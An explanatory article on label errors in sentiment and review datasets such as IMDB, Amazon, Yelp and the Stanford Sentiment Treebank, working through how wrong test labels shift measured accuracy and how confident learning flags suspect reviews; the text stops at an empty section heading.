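# Label errors in sentiment and review datasets and their effect on measured accuracy

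## Where sentiment labels come from and what counts as a wrong one

Sentiment classification is the task of sorting texts by the opinion they express, usually into positive and negative, but sometimes with a neutral class added or into five grades. The texts are mostly short and informal, such as film reviews, product reviews, tweets and comments. A sentiment classifier is a program that does this sorting. Modern classifiers learn from examples, each consisting of a text and a label such as "positive".

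Researchers divide the examples into a training set, which they use to train the classifier, and a test set of texts not used in training. The classifier's accuracy is the share of test examples for which its answer matches the label. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, random guessing yields 50%.

This procedure treats the label stored in the dataset, called the *given label*, as the right answer, but it is sometimes wrong. A *label error* is an item whose given label differs from the one that careful readers of the text would assign. *Measured accuracy* is the share of items on which a model matches the given labels, and *true accuracy* is the share on which it matches the correct ones. Published results nearly always report measured accuracy because nobody has a full set of correct labels.

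Label errors matter because researchers often rank classifiers on thin margins. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced IMDB, a widely used set of film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, and tested its own method on it. The best version of that method reached 88.89% accuracy, against 88.23% for the stronger of two baselines that used only which words occur in a review, a lead of 165 reviews out of the 25,000 in the test set. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) later reported 725 label errors in the same test set, more than four times that lead, though the count includes reviews on which the checkers reached no majority. The ranking may still be right, since the errors could have lowered both methods' scores by about the same amount.

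### Labels from stars and scores

The cheapest way to label a review is to use the score its author submitted with the text. A dataset builder can turn that score into "positive" or "negative" by a fixed rule, without anyone reading the review. The result is a *rating-derived label*.

Maas and colleagues built IMDB from 50,000 reviews, half of them positive, and split them evenly into training and test sets. They took no more than 30 reviews of any one film and put different films in the two sets. They kept the films apart because of a flaw in an older standard collection of 2,000 film reviews. In that collection, 1,299 reviews shared their film with at least one other review, and for 249 of the 406 films with several reviews, all the reviews had the same label. A classifier could learn that a certain character's name goes with praise and score well without learning much about sentiment.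 Separating the films prevents this, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong labels.

The star-based sets for Amazon and Yelp are much larger. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built them for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) because they found most open datasets too small to train neural networks that read text letter by letter. They drew on 34.7 million Amazon reviews spanning 18 years and 1.57 million Yelp reviews that Yelp had released for a 2015 research contest. From each source they made a two-class set and a five-class set, where the classifier must predict the exact number of stars.

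| Two-class dataset | Negative | Left out | Positive | Training reviews | Test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1–4 out of 10 | 5–6 | 7–10 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Amazon | 1–2 stars | 3 | 4–5 | 3,600,000 | 400,000 |
| Yelp | 1–2 stars | 3 | 4–5 | 560,000 | 38,000 |

The Yelp row contradicts the paper that introduced the dataset. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they counted one and two stars as negative and "3 and 4 positive", and the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, repeats the phrase. Taken literally, this means the positive class contains three-star reviews but no five-star ones. Davidg707 tested this in *Fix definition of positive/negative*, a post on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, by matching the texts of the two-class test set against those of the five-class test set, which records the exact stars. Among the matches, every negative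 review had one or two stars and every positive review had four or five, so the paper's description is a mistake. For Amazon, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Amazon Review Polarity* gives the right cut-offs, but it tags the annotations as "crowdsourced" and leaves the section on the annotation process blank.

More than one dataset is called "Amazon". Northcutt and colleagues used a different collection of almost ten million reviews, and they removed the two-star and four-star ones because these are hard to tell from one-star and five-star reviews and could have inflated the error count. Their estimate that 3.9% of the items are label errors, including no-majority items, therefore doesn't apply directly to the two-class set in the table. That set keeps the two-star and four-star reviews, whose text probably matches their labels less closely, but it leaves out the three-star reviews, which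 Northcutt and colleagues kept and which are probably the hardest to classify.

Rating-derived labels go wrong in two typical ways. A reviewer may misread the scale and give a 1 as the top mark, which puts a negative label on a rave. Probably more often, reviewers give the rating they intended, but their text doesn't match it. A buyer might give a novel one star because the parcel came late, then praise the novel, or a film lover might give a high rating to a film he adores but spend three hundred words on its faults. *Predicting the Sentiment Polarity and Rating of Yelp Reviews* (2015) mentions that users could write a good review and give a bad rating, or the reverse, but only as a possibility and with no count of cases.

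The cut-offs can also produce wrong labels, since a 7 from a generous reviewer may be less favorable than a 6 from a harsh one. Leaving out the middle scores reduces this problem without removing it. In IMDB, at least, each file name contains the original score, according to the dataset's own notes (Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*), so anyone can check whether a suspect "negative" review had a 1 or a 4.

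### Labels from annotators and emoticons

When a text has no score, somebody has to read it and label it. The best-known dataset labeled this way is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced it to study how the sentiment of a sentence arises from its parts. Its text comes from 10,662 snippets of film reviews that Pang and Lee had collected from Rotten Tomatoes. Half the snippets were already labeled positive and half negative, but each label reflected the verdict of the whole review the snippet came from.

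Socher and colleagues wanted a label for each sentence and every phrase inside it. They ran the snippets through a parser, a program that breaks a sentence into nested phrases. For example, "not very good" contains "very good", which contains "good". The parser split about 1,100 snippets into several sentences, which brought the total to 11,855 sentences and 215,154 distinct phrases. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated each phrase with a slider. The slider started at neutral and had 25 positions, from very negative to very positive. Most workers stopped at one of five marked positions and rarely used the extremes, so Socher and colleagues merged the 25 positions into five classes.

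SST-2, the two-class version, drops the neutral sentences and merges the two positive classes into one and the two negative classes into another. *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2019) lists the number of sentences in each of the five original classes. By those counts, SST-2 should have 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative sentences.

The typical error here comes from missing context. Socher and colleagues drew the phrases at random so that the rest of a sentence would not influence the judgement of one part. As a result, workers had to rate fragments such as "nerdy folks", which appears in the paper's picture of the labelling screen and could be either an insult or an affectionate reference to the film's audience. Whole sentences have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the meaning of an ironic sentence may depend on the one before it.

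Careless workers are the other familiar source of error. When a slider starts at neutral, a hurried worker can submit "neutral" without reading anything. Using three judges per phrase reduces the effect of such labels. SST-2 is probably less affected than the five-class version, because dropping the neutral class removes many of the sentences that such a worker would have mislabeled.

Both people and automatic methods have been used to label tweets. Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues (2019) describe the dataset for the 2013 round of SemEval, a recurring contest in language processing, for which they paid Mechanical Turk workers to label tweets. One part of the contest covered single expressions within a tweet, and the other covered the whole message. The copy of the whole-message data that Barnes and colleagues used has 9,287 tweets, of which 4,478 are neutral, 3,499 positive and 1,310 negative.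 An annotator of tweets has even less context than an annotator of review sentences, because a tweet may answer another tweet or refer to a match that ended a minute earlier, and the annotator sees neither.

Emoticons can supply sentiment labels automatically. In *Twitter Sentiment Classification Using Distant Supervision*, Go, Bhayani and Huang (2009) collected 800,000 tweets with happy emoticons and 800,000 with sad ones. They used each emoticon as the label and deleted it from the text so that a classifier would have to rely on the words. The dataset is now known as Sentiment140, and its description on Hugging Face calls the emoticons "noisy labels". Some of the noise comes from irony, as when a happy emoticon ends a complaint. Deleting the emoticons adds more. For example, "On the train :)" becomes "On the train", which is still labeled "positive" although nothing in the words supports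 that label.

### Mistakes, ambiguous texts and inconsistent labels

People often mean different things by "wrong label", so it helps to keep apart three terms defined in *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022). A label is *incorrect* if the item has a single true label and the dataset gives another. The paper's example is Durban, the South African city, labelled as a person in a set of news texts where annotators mark names. An item is *ambiguous* if at least two labels are valid in its context. For example, "visiting" in "They were visiting relatives" can be a verb or an adjective. Labels are *inconsistent* if annotators resolved such a choice differently for similar items. In the same news texts, "Wimbledon" in "Wimbledon champion" is labelled a place in the body of an article and "miscellaneous" in its headline.

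The same distinctions apply to sentiment. If a reviewer misreads the scale and gives a rave review a negative rating, the label is a mistake that anyone who reads the review can correct. A sentence that praises the acting but criticizes the script is ambiguous if it can have only one label. Barnes and colleagues found many such mixed sentences among those that classifiers get wrong, and they attribute the problem to the format, which allows only one label for a sentence that expresses two opinions. Labels can also be inconsistent. Barnes and colleagues list the idiom "a bit hit-or-miss" as neutral, but a second annotator could reasonably read it as mildly negative. Either label is defensible, but if a test set labels the phrase neutral in one sentence and negative in the next, no consistent reading of it will match both labels.

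Inconsistency is also the hardest of these problems to see in reviews. The usual method is to compare items with nearly identical wording, but Klie and colleagues point out that this works badly for text classification, where similar wordings seldom recur. Amazon reviews may be a partial exception. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an early version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, notes a large number of reviews with the same title and text. If two copies had different star ratings, the inconsistency would be obvious.

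A plain mistake can be corrected by replacing the label. For an ambiguous text, which has no single correct label, Klie and colleagues list other remedies, which are removing the item, rewriting the annotators' instructions, or storing a *soft label* that records how opinion divides. Studies in which several people recheck each item approximate this distinction by measuring how far the checkers agree. A *correctable error* is a label error for which most checkers agree on the same replacement. A *no-majority item* is one on which no label, including the given one, wins a majority. Many no-majority items are presumably ambiguous texts, although inattentive checkers can produce them too. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes no-majority items and how the study defines an error. Klie and colleagues, for example, also call inconsistent labels "incorrect" unless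 they state otherwise.

In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute most disagreement among annotators to the texts rather than to carelessness. They cite a finding that large language models do well on items where human annotators agree and fail where annotators cannot reach consensus. The inference is reasonable, because careless annotators would disagree on easy texts as well as hard ones, and a model should have no special difficulty with the easy ones. But the pattern concerns disagreement in general, and any particular dataset could still contain many careless errors. Xiao and colleagues add that when more than a fifth of a dataset's labels are wrong, the instructions to the annotators are the more likely cause.

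### Whose sentiment the label records

All of these definitions assume that a correct label exists, or at least a set of defensible ones. For sentiment, there is a prior dispute over whether the label should record what the author felt or what a reader would take from the text.

Suppose a man writes this about a film:

> Two hours of people shouting in a kitchen. The ending makes no sense, and my wife was asleep before it came.

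A reviewer might give a film 8 out of 10 but write two sentences about it that hardly anyone would call positive. Under IMDB's rule, the score makes the review positive. If the label is meant to record the author's sentiment, it is right unless the score misstates his opinion. He might have hit 8 when he meant 3, for example, but the text can't show whether he did. If the label is meant to record how readers judge the text, it is wrong. If he added "I have seen it four times," readers would start to disagree, and the review would become ambiguous rather than plainly mislabelled. The addition wouldn't change whether the label matches the author's sentiment, because the score would still be 8.

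A classifier given only the two original sentences will most likely output "negative". This counts as an error in measured accuracy. Whether it also counts as one in true accuracy depends on whose judgment determines the correct label.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a sentiment label should reflect the attitude of the person who posted the text, at the time of posting, and should not vary with the annotator. They contrast sentiment with tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the label stands for a widely shared reading. They therefore consider the score-based labels of IMDB and Amazon less prone to inconsistency, and are more suspicious of tweets labelled by strangers. They relabelled a sample of those tweets with the help of other posts by the same people. The author's attitude also matters in practice, because a company that sorts its reviews usually wants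 to know whether its customers are pleased, and the customers choose the star ratings themselves. Xiao and colleagues don't apply the principle to every task, however, and write that whether a post is offensive is mainly for readers and social consensus to decide.

The argument for using the reader's judgement is that the classifier has only the text to work with. Maas and colleagues set the task as predicting whether a review is positive or negative "given the review text". If the answer depends on something outside the text, a classifier can get it right only by luck, and the item adds noise to the test. A defender of the author's view could reply that the text may contain cues a casual reader misses. People who complain about films they love may do it in a recognisable tone, and a classifier with millions of examples might learn to detect it. That is possible, but it won't work for every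 such review, and the one about the kitchen contains very little for a classifier to detect.

SST is a rare case where the same material has been labeled by both the writer's intention and the reader's perception. Pang and Lee's original labels, which Socher and colleagues describe as reflecting the writer's overall intention, had no neutral class. When Mechanical Turk workers judged the sentences as readers, 2,242 of the 11,855, or about 19%, came out neutral. This figure probably overstates the gap between writers and readers. The original labels belonged to whole reviews, so part of the change comes from taking sentences out of context, and the slider's starting position may have added some neutral votes. Even so, a fair share of these sentences gave readers no clear sign of the writer's verdict.

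Defining a label error by what careful readers would assign puts the reader's judgment ahead of the reviewer's. This choice is partly one of convenience, because it is easier to hire readers than to reach people who reviewed films fifteen years ago. Readers who recheck a label derived from a reviewer's rating can establish that the text doesn't support it, but not that the reviewer felt otherwise. Someone who thinks the correct label is the one that matches what the reviewer felt could therefore accept every error count for IMDB and still maintain that most of the labels counted as errors are correct.

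## How wrong test labels change measured accuracy: the arithmetic

Once careful readers have settled which labels are correct, calculating how much the wrong ones change a model's score requires only the share of wrong labels and the model's answers on the mislabeled texts.

Let *e* be the label error rate, excluding no-majority items, since a text without a correct label can't count toward true accuracy. Northcutt and colleagues also drop such items before they compute accuracy on corrected labels. Let *s* be the model's true accuracy on the correctly labeled items and *r* its true accuracy on the mislabeled ones.

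On a correctly labeled item, a right answer matches the given label, so these items add (1 − *e*)*s* to both accuracies. On a mislabeled item with only two classes, the right answer fails to match the given label and the wrong answer matches it. The mislabeled items therefore add *er* to true accuracy but *e*(1 − *r*) to measured accuracy:

> true accuracy = (1 − *e*)*s* + *er*
>
> measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*s* + *e*(1 − *r*)

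Subtracting true accuracy from measured accuracy removes the shared term:

> measured accuracy − true accuracy = *e*(1 − 2*r*)

Measured accuracy is *e* below true accuracy if the model is right on every mislabeled item (*r* = 1), and *e* above it if the model reproduces every label error (*r* = 0). At *r* = 0.5 the gains and losses cancel, so measured accuracy equals true accuracy even though some labels are wrong. This arithmetic is the same however the errors arose.

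### The ceiling, and scores above it

A flawless model has *r* = 1 and makes no mistakes elsewhere, so its measured accuracy is 1 − *e*, which is the accuracy ceiling. In a test set of 1,000 reviews with 30 label errors, the ceiling is 97%. If another 10 reviews are no-majority items and stay in the test set, the ceiling is between 96% and 97%, because a flawless model could match anywhere from none to all of their given labels.

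A model that makes real mistakes can still score above the ceiling. Suppose one scores 98% on the 1,000 reviews, 30 of which are mislabeled. At most 970 of its 980 matches can come from correctly labeled reviews, so it must have reproduced at least 10 of the label errors.

Chance is unlikely to explain such a score unless the test set is small. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that no classifier's expected accuracy on new items can exceed 1 − *e*, and that only a flawless classifier reaches it, if two conditions hold. A label's chance of being wrong must depend only on the item's true class, and the correct label must still be the most common one within each class. A score clearly above 1 − *e* therefore suggests that the errors depend on the texts themselves and that the model has learned the pattern.

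A classifier that scores above the ceiling most likely learned to match wrong test labels from its training set. Rating-derived labels follow the same rule in training and test sets, so a classifier can learn from one-star reviews about late parcels that such complaints go with "negative", then apply this to test reviews that praise the book itself. But a classifier can also match a wrong label without having learned the error in training, for example when it and a hurried annotator both miss the irony in a tweet. The estimate of *e*, the share of wrong test labels, could also be too high. A model that scores below the ceiling may still have learned many label errors, because its ordinary mistakes lower its score.

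Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 models on mislabeled pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using only those for which checkers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. They suggest that larger models learn systematic labeling errors that smaller ones don't. On the whole test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the rankings.

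That may be right, but they used ResNet-50, a relative of ResNet-18, to select the suspect images and propose new labels, which probably favored models that resemble it. The same comparison would also mislead for two-class sentiment, where any prediction that matches a wrong label is itself wrong, so correcting the labels always reverses the ranking on the mislabeled items. The informative figures are *r* itself and how it differs between models.

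### Errors unrelated to the model's mistakes

Researchers seldom know *r*, because finding it requires the correct labels. The usual way around this is to assume that the label errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes. The model is then as accurate on mislabeled items as on the rest, so *r* and *s* both equal the true accuracy, *a*:

> measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

The first term counts right answers on correctly labeled items. The second counts wrong answers that happen to coincide with wrong labels. Solving for *a* recovers the true accuracy from the measured one:

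> *a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

For two models on the same test set, the part of the formula without *a* cancels, so the measured gap is the true gap times 1 − 2*e*. With 3% errors, a true lead of 1 point shrinks on average to 0.94 points. The better model stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same factor in terms of the share of correct labels.

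*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) is an early treatment of the two-class case. It assumes a known mislabeling rate and a classifier statistically independent of the labeler, and it also derives bounds on the true error for when independence fails. According to *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024), an expression for any number of classes followed in 2009. Su's review lists only four earlier works on testing with wrong labels, far fewer than on training with them. The oldest, from 1994, concerns volcanoes on Venus, where labels could not be checked on site.

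The assumption of unrelated errors fits some labeling mistakes better than others. MIT's *Label Errors* (2024), a lecture on finding mislabeled data, mentions people who click one star instead of five. That slip is unrelated to the review's wording, so a classifier should do as well on these reviews as on any others. On mixed reviews, however, both the label and the classifier are more likely to be wrong, which puts *r* below *a* and makes the loss smaller than the formula predicts.

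The inverted formula also requires an accurate value for *e*. A measured accuracy of 92.3% implies a true accuracy of 95.0% if 3% of the labels are wrong, but 94.1% if 2% are wrong and 96.0% if 4% are. Changing the error rate by one point therefore changes the estimated true accuracy by about one point. If the measured accuracy is above the ceiling, the formula gives a true accuracy above 100%, a sign that either the error rate or the assumption is wrong. Su also cites Holodnak and colleagues (2018), who empirically compared ways to estimate accuracy from several labelers and found that methods that assumed independent labelers became less reliable as the labelers' errors became more alike.

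### A worked example

The invented test set of 1,000 reviews again has 30 label errors and no items that lack a majority. Model A has a true accuracy of 90%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, so it is right on 873 of the 970 correctly labeled reviews and 27 of the 30 mislabeled ones. It matches the given label on those 873 and on the 3 mislabeled reviews it gets wrong, for a measured accuracy of 876 out of 1,000, or 87.6%. The inverted formula gives (0.876 − 0.03) / 0.94 = 0.90, which is the true accuracy.

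The table shows two versions of Model B, both with a true accuracy of 88%. The first version's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, apart from rounding to whole reviews, and the second has learned most of the label errors.

| Model | Right on 970 correctly labeled | Right on 30 mislabeled | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 873 | 27 | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| B, unrelated mistakes | 854 | 26 | 88.0% | 85.8% |
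| B, learned errors | 874 | 6 | 88.0% | 89.8% |

If B's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, B trails A by 1.8 points instead of 2.0, and the ranking is right. If B has learned the label errors, it leads by 2.2 points, although it is still the worse model. B's score is more than 7 points below the 97% ceiling, so it would not look suspicious.

Applying the two-class formula to each model and subtracting shows how large a lead the errors can overturn:

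> measured gap = true gap − 2*e*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)

In the example this is 2.0 − 2 × 3 × (0.9 − 0.2) = −2.2 points. Since the two values of *r* can't differ by more than 1, label errors can reverse only true leads smaller than 2*e*, here 6 points. On IMDB, the method of Maas and colleagues led its simpler baseline by 0.66 points. At an error rate of 3%, label errors alone could produce that lead if the two methods' true accuracy on the mislabeled reviews differed by 11 points.

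Dorner and Hardt state the condition in terms of the items on which two models disagree, since the other items add equally to both scores. The better model keeps its expected lead if the labels are at least as accurate on the items only it gets right as on the items only the worse model gets right. In their example, the condition fails because the worse model has trained on part of the test set. It would also fail for a model that had learned the late-parcel pattern, even if that model had never seen a test review.

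It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove that only one kind of label error guarantees that the best model still ranks first, whatever the models and data. Each class must have the same error rate, the wrong labels must spread evenly over the other classes, and the correct label must stay the most common. They also trained decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, on data with 42% uneven label errors. The tree depth with the best measured accuracy had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best depth. But when they trained a neural network on the same data, measured and true accuracy peaked at almost the same point in training. Whether heavy, uneven errors make measured accuracy misleading therefore depends partly on the type of model.

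### More classes, and rare ones

With more than two classes, a model can give a mislabeled item a label that is neither the correct one nor the dataset's. Let *w* be the share of mislabeled items on which the model gives the same wrong label as the dataset. Measured accuracy minus true accuracy is then *e*(*w* − *r*). With two classes, *w* is 1 − *r*, which gives the earlier formula. A model that is always correct still has a measured accuracy of 1 − *e*.

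If the errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes and fall evenly on the *k* − 1 wrong classes, a mistaken model hits the dataset's wrong label once in *k* − 1 tries:

> measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* / (*k* − 1)

Toner and Storkey state the same relation in terms of the share of wrong answers. The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *ke*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of classes and *e* is the share of wrong labels. With 3% wrong labels, this factor is about 0.96 for five classes and 0.94 for two.

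Errors in star ratings are not spread evenly, though. Someone who misjudges a four-star review will more often choose five stars than one, and so will a classifier. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and a model has a true accuracy of 60% on both mislabeled and correctly labeled reviews. With evenly spread errors, its measured accuracy is 55%. If the label errors and the model's mistakes always land on the same neighboring class, its measured accuracy is 58%.

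Label errors lower the score for a class more when that class is rare. If 100 of 2,000 comments are really negative and 3% of the labels in each class are wrong, the dataset labels 154 comments "negative", but 57 of these are really positive. A classifier that is 90% accurate on both classes will call about 93 of the 154 negative, so it appears to find only 60% of the negative comments. Its measured overall accuracy falls much less, from 90% to 87.6%.

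Researchers who map land from satellite images have studied this problem in more detail. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) simulates a classifier that is 85% accurate on each of two classes. When its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors and one class is very rare, its measured success rate on that class can drop from 85% to 15%. When the mistakes and the label errors tend to occur on the same items, measured accuracy in the simulations is too high instead. In the scenarios of *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data*, a 10% error in the reference labels understates the success rate on a class by 18.5% if the errors are independent and overstates it by 12.3% if they are correlated. By the two-class formula, label errors inflate overall accuracy only when the model is wrong on more than half of the mislabeled items, so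 a weak correlation may not inflate it.

### Compared with sampling error

Even with perfect labels, measured accuracy would vary from one test set to another, because each set is a sample of the texts the model might be given. For a measured accuracy *m* on *n* items, the standard error is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), and about 95% of test sets give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the expected value.

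The table compares this variation with the effect of label errors on the 25,000 test reviews of IMDB and the 872 sentences of the SST-2 development set, which was intended for tuning models but is also used to report results. For illustration, the calculations use a 3% label error rate in both sets, a model with a true accuracy of 95%, and a second model that is 1 point less accurate and gives a different answer on 6% of items.

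| Effect, in percentage points | IMDB test set | SST-2 development set |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error of one score | ±0.33 | ±1.8 |
| Shift in that score from unrelated label errors | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Sampling error of the gap between the models | ±0.30 | ±1.6 |
| Change in the gap from unrelated label errors | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Change in the gap if *r* differs by 10 points | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Label errors affect a single IMDB score about eight times as much as sampling error does. On the 872-sentence development set, they affect it only slightly more. Unrelated label errors have little effect on the gap between two models on either set, so someone who only wants to know which model is better can mostly ignore them. If the models differ in how many errors they have learned, the change in the gap is twice the sampling error on IMDB, but it would be too small to distinguish from sampling error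 on the development set.

A larger test set reduces the sampling error but not the shift. If the label error rate is known, the inverted formula removes the shift but widens the margin of error. Lam and Stork calculated how many items with unreliable labels are needed to match one perfectly labeled item when estimating accuracy this way, and found the number surprisingly low for realistic error rates. Under the table's assumptions, the standard-error formula gives about 1.7.

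Dorner and Hardt conclude that, for ranking models, money is better spent on more texts than on more annotators per text. Suppose each annotator is right 90% of the time. A majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time, which raises the measured gap between two models from 0.80 to about 0.94 of the true gap. Spending the same money on three times as many texts cuts the sampling error by a factor of 1.7, which helps more. They prove the result for large budgets and two classes, and a numerical search over billions of settings found no exception. But they exempt cases where a model's exact accuracy matters more than its rank, or where errors favor the worse model. The first case includes comparing a published score with a ceiling, and the second arises from learned errors.

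### Why errors in training labels act differently

An error in a test label changes the score but not the model. Errors in training labels can make the model itself worse, which would lower its accuracy even on a perfectly labeled test set. Toner and Storkey trained a network on images of handwritten digits with randomly corrupted labels. Its true accuracy was 34% when they let training run to its end, and 88% when they stopped once accuracy on a separate, equally corrupted set no longer improved.

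A model can overcome wrong training labels by learning from many similar examples. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with eight possible inputs, each of which gets a wrong label a quarter of the time. A model that sees each input once memorizes the wrong labels along with the right ones, and its true accuracy is 75%. With 32 examples in their illustration, most labels for every input are correct. The best model then matches only 75% of its training labels but has a true accuracy of 100%. Similar items in a test set can't correct a wrong label in this way, because scoring compares each answer only with that item's own label.

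A classifier can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that the best email filters make fewer errors than the user-feedback labels used to train them. They consider such labels appropriate for training but problematic for testing. When a model is more accurate than its test labels, most of its measured mistakes may be correct answers. For example, if 3% of the labels are wrong and the model's true accuracy is 98%, the formula for unrelated errors gives a measured accuracy of 95.1%, and about 60% of the apparent mistakes are correct answers on mislabeled items.

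Averaging only helps with errors that don't follow a pattern. According to MIT's lecture, the well-known claims that neural networks can cope with wrong training labels assume uniformly random errors, and usually don't carry over to real data. If most training reviews that mention a late parcel have a negative label, adding more of them strengthens the model's false association between late parcels and negative sentiment. When the test labels come from the same star ratings, the model's true accuracy falls while its measured accuracy may rise. Northcutt and colleagues recommend prioritizing the quality of the test labels, even if that leaves only enough money for worse training labels.

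## Audits that flag suspect reviews and have people check them

The formulas for measured accuracy require an error rate, and the direct way to find one is to have several people reread every review. That would be expensive for the 25,000 test reviews of IMDB and impractical for ten million Amazon reviews. In the best-known audit, Northcutt and colleagues avoided most of the reading by using a classifier to pick out reviews whose labels looked suspect, then paying people to check only those. A review that an automatic method picks out is a *flagged item*, even if its label is correct.

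They flagged suspect reviews with *confident learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which compares the given labels with a classifier's probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong and rank the most suspicious items. It doesn't require any labels already confirmed as correct.

### How confident learning works

The procedure starts with a classifier's probability for each class on each item. The classifier must not have trained on that item, because it may have memorized a wrong label. Such predictions are called *out-of-sample predictions*, and cross-validation is the usual way to get one for every item. It splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a classifier on three of them and predicts the fourth, then repeats this until every part has been predicted. Klie and colleagues found that methods of this kind miss substantially more errors without cross-validation.

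For both review datasets, Northcutt and colleagues used FastText, a fast and fairly simple classifier that relies mostly on which words a text contains. When a dataset had a separate training set, as IMDB does, they trained on that first, then continued training on the test set with cross-validation. Their Amazon collection has no separate test set, so they cross-validated on all of it.

Next, each class gets its own threshold:

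> threshold for class *j* = average probability of *j* among the items whose given label is *j*

Separate thresholds are useful because a classifier often gives higher probabilities for one class than for another. Suppose it gives "positive" an average probability of 95% on reviews labeled positive, but gives "negative" an average of only 70% on reviews labeled negative. A probability of 80% is then below average for a review labeled positive but above average for one labeled negative. A single cut-off at 50% would ignore this difference and assign too many reviews to the class that tends to get higher probabilities.

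The third step counts items by given label and apparent class. An item's apparent class is the one whose threshold its probability for that class reaches. If several classes qualify, it is the most probable of them. Items that reach no threshold are left out, which helps with texts that fit none of the classes. The counts go into a matrix with a row for each given label and a column for each apparent class. Items off the diagonal, where the label and apparent class differ, are suspected errors.

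With two classes, no review can reach both thresholds unless the classifier is useless. A review's two probabilities add up to 100%, but the two thresholds add up to more than 100% whenever the average probability of "positive" is higher for reviews labeled positive than for those labeled negative. This always leaves a middle band of probabilities in which a review counts for neither class.

Because of the reviews in this band, the rows of the matrix don't add up to the number of items with each label. The fourth step scales them so that they do:

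> estimated share of items with given label *i* and true label *j* = (count in cell *i*, *j* ÷ total of row *i*) × (items labeled *i* ÷ all items)

This scaling treats the uncounted items as having the same proportion of errors as the counted items with the same label. The estimated error rate is the sum of the off-diagonal shares.

Finally, Northcutt and colleagues use each item's margin to decide which items to flag. The margin is the probability of the item's given label minus the highest probability of any other label. If the estimated error rate is 5%, they flag the 5% of items with the lowest margins.

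### An example with ten reviews

Suppose a classifier has produced the following out-of-sample probabilities for ten invented reviews.

| Review | Given label | Probability positive | Probability negative | Apparent class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.98 | 0.02 | positive | 0.96 |
| 2 | positive | 0.96 | 0.04 | positive | 0.92 |
| 3 | positive | 0.62 | 0.38 | none | 0.24 |
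| 4 | positive | 0.60 | 0.40 | none | 0.20 |
| 5 | positive | 0.58 | 0.42 | none | 0.16 |
| 6 | positive | 0.04 | 0.96 | negative | −0.92 |
| 7 | negative | 0.05 | 0.95 | negative | 0.90 |
| 8 | negative | 0.09 | 0.91 | negative | 0.82 |
| 9 | negative | 0.34 | 0.66 | none | 0.32 |
| 10 | negative | 0.60 | 0.40 | none | −0.20 |

The threshold for "positive" is the average positive probability of reviews 1 to 6, which is 0.63. The threshold for "negative" is the average negative probability of reviews 7 to 10, which is 0.73. Five reviews reach a threshold. Reviews 1 and 2 count as positive, while 6, 7 and 8 count as negative.

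The row for positive labels therefore contains two apparent positives and one apparent negative, which are three of the six reviews with that label. Scaling doubles these counts to four and two. The row for negative labels contains two apparent negatives, which scaling doubles to four. Two of the ten reviews are now off the diagonal, so the estimated error rate is 20% and the procedure flags the two reviews with the lowest margins, reviews 6 and 10.

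Review 10 never reached a threshold, and it is on the list only because scaling raised the estimate from one error to two. By default, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang flag only the items counted off the diagonal, here just review 6. The lecture notes for MIT's *Label Errors and Confident Learning* describe a cell-by-cell rule, which would flag the two positive-labeled reviews with the highest probability of being negative, 6 and 5. All three rules flag review 6, the obvious suspect, but they differ on the borderline reviews.

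Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that, under certain conditions, the count finds every label error with no false alarms. One condition is that an item's chance of getting a wrong label depends only on its true class. Another is that items in a class are more likely than items in any other class to get that class's label. The classifier's probabilities can be wrong, as long as each falls on the same side of the threshold as an ideal probability would.

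Reviews probably violate the first condition. A one-star review that praises a book but complains about a late parcel is far more likely to have a wrong label than a five-star review that calls the book a masterpiece. In an appendix, Northcutt and colleagues describe two ways the condition on the probabilities can fail. If the probability of the true class is too low, the procedure misses the error. If the probability of some other class is too high, the procedure counts the item under that class, which can turn a correct label into a suspected error. Checking the flagged items reveals these false alarms but not the missed errors.

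### What the crowd workers found

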